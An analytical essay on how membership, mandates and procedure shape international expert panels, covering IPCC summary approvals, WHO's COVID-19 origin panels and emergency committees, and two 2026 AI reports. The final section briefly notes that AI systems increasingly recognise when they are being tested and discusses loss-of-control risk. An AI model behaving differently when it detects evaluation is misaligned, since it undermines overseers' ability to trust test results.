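Eight years later, delegates changed the wording about fossil fuels in the next report on cutting emissions. Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia dilutes fossil fuel phase out language with techno fixes* (2022) compares the approved summary with a draft from three weeks earlier. The final text was 22 pages longer. It qualified references to moving away from coal, oil and gas with "unabated", meaning without technology to capture the emissions. It also had a new section on carbon capture and storage, including a sentence explaining that the technology could let people use fossil fuels for longer.

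Saudi Arabia asked for the word "unabated" at least seven times in the recorded debate. Delegates came closer to altering a risk conclusion when they toned down language about the risks and feasibility of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Someone who reads only the summary might think these methods safer or more practical than they appeared in the draft.

The new wording was useful to oil producers. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over that year's UN climate talks, relied partly on the IPCC's report to claim that there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels to limit warming to 1.5°C.

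Sources told Climate Home News that Saudi Arabia was isolated on carbon capture. An observer from the charity ActionAid thought the United States was happy to stay silent and let the Saudis take the blame. If so, replacing the Saudi delegation might have made less difference than it seems, because another government could have raised the same objections.

Saudi Arabia has sometimes backed down when isolated. In 1995 it dropped an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. It did so again in 2018 over a passage on sharp cuts in fossil fuel use, according to a participant. A country that can block a sentence under no-objection consensus may still give way to avoid embarrassment.

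A dispute between the United States and China also changed the 2022 summary. The draft had a figure showing that developing countries would need four to seven times as much annual investment in cutting emissions by 2030. The United States opposed separating developed from developing countries in the figure, and China insisted on it. Delegates deleted the figure from the summary, but it stayed in the full report. In the research note, disputes like this one, over who should pay, were the most common kind.

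### How much changes before the session

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew by 17 to 53 percent between the draft that governments reviewed and the approved text. The paper also classifies all 886 changes to the summary of the 2014 report on climate impacts. The report's authors made 598 of them before the approval session, while revising the draft in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session.

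The two sets of changes had different purposes. Mach and colleagues assigned each change up to two purposes, and the table gives the main ones as shares of the total.

| Purpose | Before the session | During the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis or balance | 12% | 17% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
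| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

The last row is the closest to hedging and covers at most 34 of the 288 changes made during the session. The count doesn't show how many of these made a statement more cautious and how many made it less cautious. Delegates spent much more effort on adding examples and making findings useful to governments. They could still have altered a conclusion by changing its emphasis. The number of changes is also a limited measure of their effect, because deleting one paragraph can matter more than making 50 small clarifications.

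If authors' nationalities affect how they respond to governments, the effect is more likely to appear in the larger set of changes made before the session. Crippa and Bayer found that authors at that stage were more likely to accept comments from the countries where they worked.

Approval can also make a summary clearer. After review and approval, four of the eight summaries scored better on a standard measure of reading ease, which rewards short words and sentences. Only one scored worse on how well the text linked its words and ideas. These measures don't show whether a sentence still means what the authors intended, and adding "unabated" would barely affect them. The four researchers were also judging work they knew well. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the report whose changes they classified.

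Politically sensitive passages usually got longer. For example, the text on the global economic cost of climate change grew from 113 words to 259. The summaries of the 2007 report on impacts and the 2014 report on cutting emissions had the most deletions relative to additions, and both had unusually tense approval sessions.

Two text boxes in IPCC reports from 2014 suggest that how a session is run can matter as much as which countries attend. Both boxes covered the UN climate treaty's aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Delegates approved the box in the report on impacts after long discussion, and it grew from 445 words to 593. Later that year, delegates deleted a 156-word box on the same subject from the synthesis report. Mach and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the mood of the session and how its chairs manage it. The IPCC had the same member governments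 both times, though the boxes and the political timing differed.

### Who is still in the room at the end

The national makeup of an approval session can change before the session ends. The IPCC's March 2023 session was scheduled for Monday to Friday but ran until Sunday evening. By Saturday night, many delegates who could not change their travel plans had left, including many from developing countries. One delegate said that "the ones struggling the most are the ones that are leaving". Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, reported that only a handful of delegates from developing countries saw the final approval. *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC* (Hughes, 2024) quotes a former IPCC vice-chair, who pointed out that many of these countries had no funding to stay longer.

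Under no-objection consensus, a delegate who leaves can no longer block a sentence. This matters more for passages that delegates put off until the end, which are often the most contested, than for sentences approved earlier in the week, such as the one about emissions before 1990. Researchers could compare text that delegates settled before and after the departures, but they would have to account for the later text being harder to agree on.

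Nobody has shown that the departures changed a finding in 2023. IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, noted that many different voices had taken part and no single delegation had dominated.

Holding sessions online helps with some of this. Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2024), in *Government participation in virtual negotiations*, found that meeting online added about two people to each delegation on average. The pandemic forced the IPCC to approve the three main reports of the sixth assessment online, but it approved the synthesis reports of both the fifth and sixth assessments in person. The researchers used the synthesis reports to account for growing interest in climate change. If a country's delegation grew by three people between the two assessments for a main report and by two for the synthesis report, they attributed one extra delegate to the online format.

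Across all sessions, 147 countries took part in approving the sixth assessment, up from 134 for the fifth. Thirty-one countries joined, many of them small island states, and 18 dropped out. The schedule suited Europe, so delegates from the Pacific, East Asia and Latin America often had to take part late at night or early in the morning. Countries with more delegates tended to speak more often, but this link disappeared for countries in the least convenient time zones. An attendance list can therefore overstate how international the discussion was.

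### An IPBES plenary and the IPCC's timetable

Governments met in Windhoek, Namibia, in December 2024 to approve two IPBES summaries. Petersmann (2025), who attended as a writer for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describes the meeting in *Science or politics first*. Two groups of delegates worked in parallel, one on each summary. When the finished text on "transformative change" reached the full plenary, one delegation insisted on amendments, explaining that its only member could not have attended both groups. Some participants worried that such late changes would damage trust in the scientists and the process.

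A small delegation can therefore have great influence if it stays to the end and none if it leaves early, but it counts as one delegate in a headcount either way.

The other summary, on the links between biodiversity, water, food and health, took twice the time the organisers had allowed. Delegates fought over findings on food production, trade and the spread of farmland, and many participants complained that the added caveats made the findings less clear. The summary on transformative change caused far less trouble until the final plenary, although it had seemed more provocative because it covered inequality and the domination of nature and people. Specific findings about farming and trade may have threatened governments' interests more than broad criticism of society did.

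IPCC member countries still disagree about when to publish the next reports, and the dispute is also about who can take part. Many rich countries and many developing countries exposed to climate change want all three main reports in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India, South Africa, Algeria and Kenya opposed that schedule at a meeting in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, which the United States did not attend. The five countries argued that the schedule would leave out research from developing countries and overburden small delegations during the reviews.

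The Hangzhou meeting then ran more than 30 hours late. Many small delegations had to leave, and the others took the final decisions without them, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. Governments failed again in Lima that October. Merner (2025), in *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, thought that some countries had genuine concerns about inclusion and others were stalling.

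The dispute over the deadline could affect what the reports conclude even if the authors stay the same. A later deadline would let authors consider more research, possibly including more from poorer countries, but the findings might arrive too late for the review. The dispute also divides the Global South, so counting Southern delegates would be a poor way to tell which side had more support.

### Do the full reports show the same changes?

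Governments accept the IPCC's chapters without negotiating each sentence, so a chapter is better evidence of what the authors would have written alone than the summary is. Some changes that delegates made in 2022 affected only the summary. The figure on investment that they deleted from it stayed in the full report, as did material on organised efforts to obstruct climate policy, which Truthout reports was missing from the summary.

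Politics also influences the chapters. *Changing climate change* examines how the IPCC adopted the idea of a "carbon budget", the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. It reports that before the 2013 approval session, reviewers' comments and rumours warned the chapter's authors that some governments disliked the idea, so they took care to support each sentence in their chapter. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil did object at the session, and the budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. Anticipating objections seems to have made these authors more careful without making them more timid, and the summary's text on the budget grew from 145 words to 275.

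Governments adopt the longer version of the synthesis report page by page, which gives them more control over its wording than over a chapter's, but less than over a summary's. If the longer version is worded as softly as the summary, delegates may have influenced both.

Researchers who compare drafts of a summary could therefore also check the chapter behind it. If the chapter is already cautious, the approval session alone can't explain the summary's caution. The cause could also be the evidence, the authors or what they expected governments to accept.

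## Pandemic panels on the origin of COVID-19 and on emergency declarations

Scientists from many countries draft the text that governments negotiate at an IPCC approval session. In the first international study of COVID-19's origin, by contrast, half the team were scientists from China, the country with the most at stake. WHO later gave much the same question to SAGO, its standing group on new diseases, which had only one member from China and reached a different conclusion about a possible laboratory accident. But WHO had also changed the instructions, the mix of expertise and how the group reached decisions, and any of these could explain the difference.

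### The joint study of 2021

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animals it came from. WHO and China then negotiated the terms of a joint study. The terms didn't mention a possible laboratory accident, according to Kanebridge News' *How The WHO’s Hunt For Covid’s Origins Stumbled In China*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Governments and WHO therefore set the study's focus on animals before anyone had chosen the team's members.

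The team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members, according to the joint report (WHO, 2021). Ten of the international members were outside experts from ten countries. The other seven came from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health, and some were support staff.

China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) lists the members and their employers. Nine of the 17 Chinese members worked for public centres for disease control, two of them in Wuhan. The Wuhan centre had moved its laboratory to a site near the Huanan seafood market on December 2, 2019, just before the first known cases. These two members had a more direct interest than a Chinese zoologist in Beijing in the panel's conclusion about a laboratory origin.

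WHO looked for specialists in epidemiology, data science, diagnostic testing, food safety and animal health. It did not ask for anyone who investigates laboratory accidents. It considered geography and gender when choosing among qualified candidates, then sent China a list of ten names. China said it had no objection. Kanebridge News reports that the terms of the study gave China a veto over members. WHO's spokesman said China had not influenced the selection or objected to anyone.

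The US government proposed three experts for the WHO team, including a virologist who specialised in viruses that require high-security laboratories. WHO contacted none of them and filled the American seat with Peter Daszak, a zoologist whose organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology with American grant money. WHO said his experience was useful and posed no conflict of interest. Appointing the virologist instead would not have changed the team's national makeup, but it might have affected the discussion of laboratories more than replacing Daszak with a zoologist from another country.

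#### A show of hands

On February 8, 2021, near the end of four weeks in Wuhan, the Chinese participants and the international team sat facing each other in a hotel conference room. They heard arguments for and against four ways the virus could have reached people, then voted on each by a show of hands. The joint report says the team used an "arbitrary Likert opinion scale", a set of ordered answers.

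| Possible route | Verdict | Further studies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| From one animal species to another, then to people | Likely to very likely | Yes |
| Directly from the original animal host to people | Possible to likely | Yes |
| Through frozen food or other food products | Possible | Yes |
| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely | Only routine laboratory reviews and follow-up of any new evidence |

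The team attached no probabilities to these words. On the IPCC's scale, "extremely unlikely" means 5 percent or less, but a reader can't tell whether the team's members meant 5 percent, 1 percent or the lowest answer available.

The team argued against a laboratory accident on the grounds that no laboratory had a record of a closely related virus before December 2019, that the relevant laboratories in Wuhan were well run, and that their staff had reported no suspicious illness and had tested negative for antibodies. Much of this information came from the laboratories. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO food safety scientist who led the international side, later said that members could ask whatever they wanted but could not consult any documents, according to Manila Bulletin's *Documentary probing COVID source puts China lab back under spotlight* (2021).

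A reassuring answer is weak evidence if people would probably have given it anyway. Suppose a member puts the chance of a laboratory origin at 20 percent, and laboratory staff then say that nobody fell ill. They would certainly say this if there had been no accident. If there is also an 80 percent chance that they would say it after an accident, because they had missed it or were hiding it, their answer lowers the member's estimate only to about 17 percent. If the member could instead inspect complete records that would miss an accident only 20 percent of the time, and found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 5 percent. The team's evidence was closer to the staff's answer, but the team chose a verdict that would fit a search of complete records.

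Members told the Journal that the vote on the laboratory route was unanimous, so counting only the international votes would have given the same result. But the vote was public, and members may have hesitated to disagree in front of their hosts. Daszak said he waited until everyone else had given an opinion because of his work with the institute. A secret ballot would have been better evidence of what each member thought.

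The team's national makeup is more likely to have affected its verdict on frozen food. Chinese officials and scientists had argued that the virus might have entered the country on frozen imports, which would put its origin abroad. The team rated this route "possible", two steps above the laboratory route, and proposed further studies. Yet the joint report says that there was no conclusive evidence of people catching the virus from food, and that infection from imported frozen goods would have been "extraordinary" in 2019, when the virus was not circulating widely. There was no direct evidence for either route, and an all-international team might well have rated them closer together.

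#### The bargain over further studies

In interviews shown by the Danish broadcaster TV2 in August 2021, Ben Embarek described a dispute over whether the mission's report should mention laboratories at all. He said the two sides did not agree until 48 hours before the mission ended (quoted by Forsyth in *How China tried to suppress the lab leak investigation*). The Chinese side had at first wanted the report to leave laboratories out. His counterpart eventually accepted a discussion of the lab leak theory "on the condition we didn't recommend any specific studies to further that hypothesis" (Washington Post, quoted in The Blaze).

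U.S. Right to Know's *WHO leader and Wuhan Institute of Virology collaborator clashed in 'ugly' meeting* describes a different bargain, in which the Chinese side accepted a discussion of the laboratory theory provided that the team rated it "extremely unlikely". U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that has sought documents about a possible laboratory origin. The article adds that Ben Embarek has since distanced himself from his comments and blamed a mistranslation. The words quoted from the Post are about follow-up studies, not the verdict, and they match the joint report, which proposes specific studies for every route except the laboratory one. The match doesn't prove that there was a bargain, because a team that sincerely thought a route extremely unlikely might also have proposed no studies of it.

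Ben Embarek had told reporters in March that he felt political pressure, some of it from outside China, but that nobody had pressed him to remove anything from the report, according to The Business Standard's *WHO mission leader says felt 'political pressure,' but not to alter report*. This is compatible with his later account, which described a dispute about what to include.

The Chinese side could also object after the vote. Liang Wannian, the Chinese team's leader, said at a press briefing that the report could be published only once both sides had approved it (National Health Commission of China, *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2*, transcript, 2021). According to the joint report, every member's view had equal weight. With both sides' approval required, however, China's half of the team could have held up the report whether it had 17 members or five.

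#### Members who defended the verdict

Several international members stood by "extremely unlikely" after they had left China. Tedros discussed the verdict with them in a video call on February 15. In an email that U.S. Right to Know obtained, Daszak wrote that Tedros "openly tried to get us to change the conclusions" and that he and a colleague had argued with Tedros in a "very ugly" two-hour call. WHO's spokesman denied that Tedros had asked for a change. He said the members had complained that WHO was not supporting them, and that Tedros had told them their position was unsubstantiated. In both accounts, international members defended the verdict against the head of the organisation that had appointed them.

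Daszak had a professional interest in clearing his collaborators. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian microbiologist who had also worked on WHO's investigation of SARS, defended the verdict too. A week after the call, he wrote that the institute "looks to be run well", according to *WHO mission member says "extremely unlikely" COVID-19 escaped from Wuhan lab* (China's National Health Commission, 2021). The international team later wrote in *Nature* that its questions about laboratories had gone beyond its original mandate and produced no leads.

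Some members were less confident about how they had reached the verdict. Several said they had lacked the authority, expertise or access to examine a laboratory fully. Dwyer told the Journal that it would have been good to see the staff's test data, and that a thorough investigation would need people with forensic skills. Most of them seem to have believed that an accident was improbable, while knowing that they had not been able to check.

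### SAGO's two reports

WHO proposed 26 researchers from 26 countries for SAGO, six of whom had served on the international side of the joint study, according to Erasmus MC's *WHO unveils new 26-member panel to restart study of the pandemic’s origins* (2021). The group ended up with 27 members. Its mix of disciplines also changed, because WHO now required at least one expert in laboratory accidents. Its members came to include the head of a biosafety centre in Switzerland and a Canadian biosafety inspector.

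In its preliminary report of June 2022, SAGO said it "remains important" to consider all reasonable data on a possible laboratory incident. To assess one, the group would need evidence of all the relevant laboratories' coronavirus work and safety practices, which laboratories seldom publish.

Three members, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia, Carlos Morel of Brazil and Yungui Yang of China, objected in a footnote to including further studies of a laboratory incident. Their reason was that there was "no new scientific evidence to question the conclusion" of the joint study. *New WHO Report Affirms Need to Study SARS-CoV2 Lab Leak Theory* (Fletcher, 2022) quotes the footnote in full.

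Dedkov and Yang had helped write that conclusion. Dedkov was on the international side of the 2021 team, and Yang led the Chinese members of its molecular epidemiology group. Morel, a former president of Fiocruz, Brazil's main public health research institute, had not been on the team. Azevedo's *Member Of The WHO Committee Talks About Possible Guidelines To Investigate Pandemics* reports that after SAGO's first meeting, Morel argued for sequencing viruses already circulating. This suggests an interest in future outbreaks, but it doesn't explain why he opposed studying laboratories.

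SAGO published its second report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO), on June 27, 2025, after 52 meetings. The group concludes that the available evidence best supports the hypothesis of natural spread from animals. It says it can neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident without more information.

Of SAGO's 27 members, 23 put their names to the report. Yang, Dedkov and Sowath Ly asked WHO not to list them as authors. Ly, an epidemiologist at the Pasteur Institute in Cambodia, had not joined the 2022 footnote. Morel made the same request and resigned from SAGO on June 13, two weeks before publication. The report gives no reasons for any of the four. The objection that Dedkov, Morel and Yang made in 2022 could plausibly explain their requests, but Ly's reason is unknown. SAGO's chair, Marietjie Venter, confirmed that the group had not reached consensus, according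 to The Independent. Tedros said that some disagreement was "to be expected", Global News reports.

| | Joint study, March 2021 | SAGO, June 2022 | SAGO, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National makeup | 17 Chinese and 17 international members | 27 members, one from China | 23 named authors, none from China |
| Task | Find the animal source and the route to people | Assess all reasonable hypotheses; preliminary findings | Assess all reasonable hypotheses; updated findings |
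| Evidence | Chinese data and analyses, site visits, interviews | Mostly published research; key data on laboratories missing | Published research to 2025, briefings, government and intelligence reports; no access to raw data |
| Rule of decision | Show of hands on the verdicts; both sides approve the report | Objections recorded in a footnote | No consensus; members could withdraw their names |
| Wording on animals | "Likely to very likely", through an intermediate host | Closest known relatives found in bats; source not identified | Best supported by the available evidence |
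| Wording on laboratories | "Extremely unlikely" | "Remains important" to consider | Cannot be ruled out or proved without more information |

### How much nationality explains

China's share of the members fell from half in 2021 to one in 27 in 2022, and the wording became much more open to a laboratory origin. But Thea Fischer of Denmark, John Watson of the United Kingdom, Hung Nguyen-Viet of Viet Nam and Elmoubasher Farag of Sudan all served on the 2021 team and signed the 2025 report. Their nationalities had not changed, so something else must explain why they put their names to such different statements.

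Anyone who signed both reports may have changed their mind, but the two conclusions are compatible, because "extremely unlikely" is a claim about probability and "cannot be ruled out" is a claim about the evidence. Someone who puts the chance of a laboratory accident at 5 percent and thinks nobody has investigated it properly could sign both. Much of the change between the reports is in how the panels treated missing information. The 2021 team took the lack of any sign of an accident as grounds for the lowest rating, while SAGO declined to give a rating without the laboratories' records.

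New data explain little of the change in wording about laboratories. By 2025 scientists had found a close relative of the virus in bats in Laos and genetic traces of several wild species at the Huanan market. Chinese researchers had also tested 43,850 blood samples from before the outbreak and found no antibodies to the virus. These findings mainly concern the animal route and when the virus began to spread. WHO had asked China for laboratory staff's health records and laboratory safety documents but had not received them. The group also considered intelligence reports, which Venter called "very speculative", according to Health Policy Watch.

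Appointing fewer Chinese members might not have given the 2021 team better data. Chinese researchers had reviewed 76,253 medical records from late 2019 and found 92 patients who might have had COVID-19, but none of them did. International members had expected closer to 1,000 possible cases and asked for the anonymised records, but their hosts refused. Liang told reporters that Chinese and foreign members had worked from the same information, although Chinese law did not allow them to copy or take away some of it. A team with no Chinese members would still have needed the Chinese government's permission to see the records. SAGO, which had one Chinese member, didn't get the laboratory records it wanted either.

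The change in mandate and expertise probably mattered more than the change in national makeup. SAGO was told to consider every reasonable hypothesis and had members who knew what a laboratory inspection involves. The 2021 team was told to look for an animal source, and its members said they were not qualified to audit a laboratory. A team of 34 people from 34 countries with the same mandate and disciplines might also have given laboratories little attention.

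The decision rule also limited what dissenting members could do. If SAGO had needed every member's approval in 2022, as the joint study had needed approval from both sides, any of the three objectors could have blocked the call for laboratory studies. SAGO had no such rule, so their objection was only recorded in a footnote. Yang had much less influence on the text than the Chinese members had in 2021, partly because he was the only Chinese member and partly because he could not block it.

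Nationality probably had the most effect on the joint report's decision not to propose specific laboratory studies and on its relatively high rating for frozen food. Both were closer to the Chinese government's position than the evidence required, and Ben Embarek's account directly links the first to nationality. There is less reason to think nationality produced the low rating for a laboratory origin, because international members voted for it unanimously and defended it afterwards.

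#### State pressure and members' own judgment

Where nationality mattered, the cause may have been China's government rather than the beliefs of Chinese scientists. The government had ruled out a laboratory accident before the vote. Between 30 and 60 Chinese participants attended the meetings, and international members said these included foreign ministry officials. The ministry replied that none of its officials belonged to the expert group. Chinese scientists who privately favoured an investigation would have had strong reasons to keep quiet.

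Not all governments had this effect on their experts. When the joint report appeared, the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and 11 other countries criticised the team's lack of access to complete original data. Experts from the first three had served on the team, including Watson, an adviser to Public Health England, a government agency, and Ken Maeda, who worked at Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases. They had supported the verdict despite their governments' doubts. A member's work for a government is therefore not enough to predict the member's position, which also depends on how firm the government's view is and what consequences the member would face for disagreeing.

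Yang's objection in 2022 has several overlapping explanations. It agreed with his government's position. China's ambassador in Geneva called the joint study's conclusions "quite clear" and said it was time to send teams to other places, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *WHO Says it May Be 'Last Chance' to Find COVID Origins*. Yang also works for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so an investigation would have examined part of his employer. He had also helped write the conclusion that SAGO was reopening. A scientist from any country might have objected for the last two reasons.

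Dedkov had also helped to write the joint report, but so had at least four SAGO members who did not join his objection. Of the people who served on both panels, those from China and Russia opposed laboratory studies, and those from Denmark, the United Kingdom, Viet Nam and Sudan did not. This is the clearest national pattern in the record because all six judged the same evidence at the same time under the same mandate, but it includes only one person from each country.

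Morel's position is the hardest to explain politically. He had not written the joint report, and Brazil had no obvious interest in protecting a laboratory in Wuhan. He may have agreed with the stated reason, which is scientifically respectable. If a panel has examined a hypothesis and no new evidence has appeared, there is a case for spending limited money on other questions. But the 2021 team had not seen the records that could have produced new evidence, which weakens that argument.

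The 2025 signatories are also evidence against a simple division between blocs. Fourteen of the 23 work in the Global South, including an assistant deputy minister in Saudi Arabia's health ministry and the head of a research centre at Cuba's Institute of Tropical Medicine, although both governments have friendly relations with China.

### Emergency committees

WHO's emergency committees usually have to judge a risk within a day or two. The affected country nominates one of the roughly fifteen members. Its officials can also present its case to the committee, so the committee's makeup is only one of the government's two ways of influencing the advice.

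On January 22, 2020, the committee on the new coronavirus split almost evenly over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. It met again the next day, and several members still thought it was too early to declare one, partly because the rules allowed only a yes-or-no decision. The committee recommended that a WHO-led group support the search for the animal source, Kanebridge News reports. On January 30, the committee agreed that the outbreak was an emergency. By then, reported cases had risen from 557 to more than 7,700, and the virus had reached 18 countries outside China. The committee's membership was essentially the same, so new information explains its change of advice far better than nationality does.

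A single appointment can also matter most when a committee is almost evenly split. Replacing one or two of the doubters on January 22 might have led the committee to recommend declaring an emergency eight days earlier. WHO publishes the names of committee members but not their votes, so outsiders can't tell whether the doubters came from particular countries, or even what the Chinese nominee advised.

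In 2022 a committee considered mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash and was spreading in many countries where it had been rare. In June its members opposed declaring an emergency by 11 to 3. In July, when cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 16,000, they opposed it by 9 to 6. Tedros declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. If two of the nine had been replaced with people who favoured a declaration, the committee would have supported it by 8 to 7, and the outcome would have been the same.

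There were mpox cases in about 75 countries, so a committee of fifteen could not have included a nominee from each. A rule that gives the affected country a nominee works best for an outbreak in one place. The timing of the committee's first meeting may have mattered more than its membership. Mpox had circulated in central and western Africa for decades, but WHO did not convene an emergency committee on it until it spread widely in Europe and the Americas, so African experts had no such committee through which to advise on the earlier outbreaks.

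Members can also agree on how an outbreak will probably develop but disagree on whether it is an emergency, much as national vaccine committees set different age limits while accepting similar figures on blood clots. Because individual votes are secret, a study of whether members' countries predict their advice would have to compare whole committees. WHO has convened only about a dozen committees since 2009, for very different diseases, which is too few to separate the effect of membership from that of the disease.

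Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect for most countries in September 2025. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but not the intermediate level below an emergency that might have helped the divided committee of January 2020. They also kept the affected country's seat on the committee and the Director-General's final say.

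## Two international AI reports compared

WHO's two panels on the origin of COVID-19 had different leaders and different instructions, but Yoshua Bengio helped lead both of the international AI reports that appeared in 2026. He chaired the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, and co-chairs the UN's AI panel, which published its preliminary report in July. Both groups warn of severe harms, but the UN panel writes much more about inequality between countries. Its members also come from more parts of the world than the safety report's writers do. The wider membership may not explain the difference in emphasis, because the safety report's writers deliberately left some broader subjects to the UN.

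### Who wrote each report

The safety report had 33 writers besides Bengio. Its advisory panel had members nominated by 29 countries, including China, Kenya, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and by the EU, the OECD and the UN. The advisers gave only technical feedback. The writers decided how to use it and had "full discretion" over the content, while Bengio had ultimate responsibility. The writers' national makeup therefore probably affects the text more than the advisers' does.

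The writers were much less international than the advisers. Judging by the employers listed beside their names, about a third worked in the United States and another third in the United Kingdom. Most of the rest worked in Canada or the EU. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, appears to have had an employer in the Global South. The list doesn't give nationalities, so the group could be more varied by citizenship.

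The UN panel's 40 members also had full discretion over their text. The UN lists eight members as African nationals and four as nationals of Latin American or Caribbean countries. At least four of the eight Africans work in Europe or North America, so the contrast with the safety report is smaller, but still present, if members are counted by where they work.

The two groups were not independent. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the safety report. The UN panel also cites the safety report repeatedly and uses its term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had worked separately.

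### What the two summaries cover

The executive summaries are easy to compare because each has roughly 1,400 words. The table shows the number of words on each subject in each summary, rounded to the nearest five. A sentence counts only if it is mainly about one risk, so sentences that list several risks or mention one only in passing are left out. The rank is the order in which the subjects first have their own sentence.

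| Subject | Safety report: rank | Words | UN report: rank | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal access, capacity and harm | In passing | 0 | 1 | 170 |
| Concentration of power | Absent | 0 | 2 | 105 |
| Child safety | Absent | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Mental health and personal autonomy | 8 | 65 | 4 | 25 |
| Information integrity | 2 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 50 | 6 | 15 |
| Loss of control | 6 | 75 | 7 | 85 |
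| Jobs | 7 | 70 | 8 | 80 |
| Fraud, blackmail and intimate images | 1 | 35 | In passing | 0 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 4 | 65 | In passing | 0 |
| Reliability | 5 | 55 | In passing | 0 |
| Language and culture | Absent | 0 | In passing | 0 |

Nearly a fifth of the UN summary is about unequal access or concentrated power. The safety summary has only two phrases on unequal access, one about AI's uneven use around the world and one about how open models help groups with fewer resources. The term "human rights" appears twice in the UN summary but not in the safety summary. Another reader might classify some sentences differently, but not enough to eliminate the gap on inequality.

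The full reports differ in the same way. Four of the eight sections in the UN report's chapter on evidence are about concentration, uneven access, countries' capacity to influence AI, or human rights, while none of the eight sections in the safety report's chapter on risks is mainly about these subjects. The UN report states that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. It also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.

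A word count of the summaries misses the UN panel's interest in language. The full report describes machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "antibiotics" as "insecticides", mistakes that could kill a patient. The executive summary covers language in only a few phrases, such as "cultural and linguistic erasure".

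The UN panel gave slightly more space to losing control of advanced AI than the safety summary did, the opposite of what one would expect if experts from poorer countries cared less about that risk. Biological weapons get 65 words in the safety summary but only the word "biotechnology" in a UN list of possible misuses. The UN panel concluded that its non-military mandate excludes the military aspects of biological and chemical misuse. It could still have written more about private individuals or groups making such weapons, which its full report lists among the gaps in the evidence.

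### How certain the two groups sound

Neither summary uses calibrated language, so a reader can't turn its warnings into probabilities. The hedges still differ.

| Risk | Safety report | UN report |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving | Reliable methods of keeping control "are lacking" |
| Biological misuse | It is "difficult to assess" how far material barriers still stop people | Advanced abilities "may allow" novices to misuse AI |
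| Cyberattacks | Attackers already use AI; whether they gain more than defenders "remains uncertain" | Criminals already use AI; no hedge |
| Information integrity | Real-world manipulation is "not yet widespread" | AI is contributing to a "gradual erosion" |
| Child safety | Absent | Abuse material circulates more often; no hedge |
| Unequal access | Use is "highly uneven"; no hedge | The South is "lagging far behind"; no hedge |
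| Concentration of power | Absent | It "could enable authoritarian capture" |
| Language and culture | Absent | Erasure is something to avoid; no estimate of how likely it is |

The safety report more often states how good the evidence is. For at least four of the eight risks in its summary, it notes limited data, unresolved questions or disagreement among experts. The UN panel relies more on "may" and "could", and puts many of its doubts in a final chapter on evidence gaps. Someone who reads only the summaries could therefore think the UN panel is surer of its findings than it is.

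The two groups' statements on loss of control are compatible, because today's systems might be unable to escape human control even though nobody knows how to control much more capable ones. Both summaries also mention that AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio helped lead both groups, so one person could evidently accept both descriptions.

The UN panel's hedging also varies within the report. One section refers to documented cases of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, while a later box on elections notes that some experts dispute such accounts. The panel first met in March 2026 and finished about three months later, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. A large group writing that quickly could easily produce inconsistencies, whatever its members' nationalities.

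### Explanations other than nationality

The groups' different mandates explain much of the gap in coverage. The 2025 edition of the safety report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio chaired both editions, but for 2026 he and his team dropped these subjects and narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement broader assessments such as the UN panel's. The UN General Assembly asked its panel to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for an audience that includes every member state.

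But the mandate did not specify how the UN panel should divide up its summary. The panel chose what it considered most pressing and put unequal access ahead of every other risk. Its members' nationalities could have influenced that choice, but so could the governments that wrote the mandate, by asking for a report on impacts as well as dangers.

The two summaries are almost equally long, so length explains little of the difference between them. Length matters more in the full reports. The safety report has seven pages on biological and chemical weapons and eight on loss of control. The UN panel covered all its subjects in a main text of 36 pages, so it had to leave out detail on most of them.

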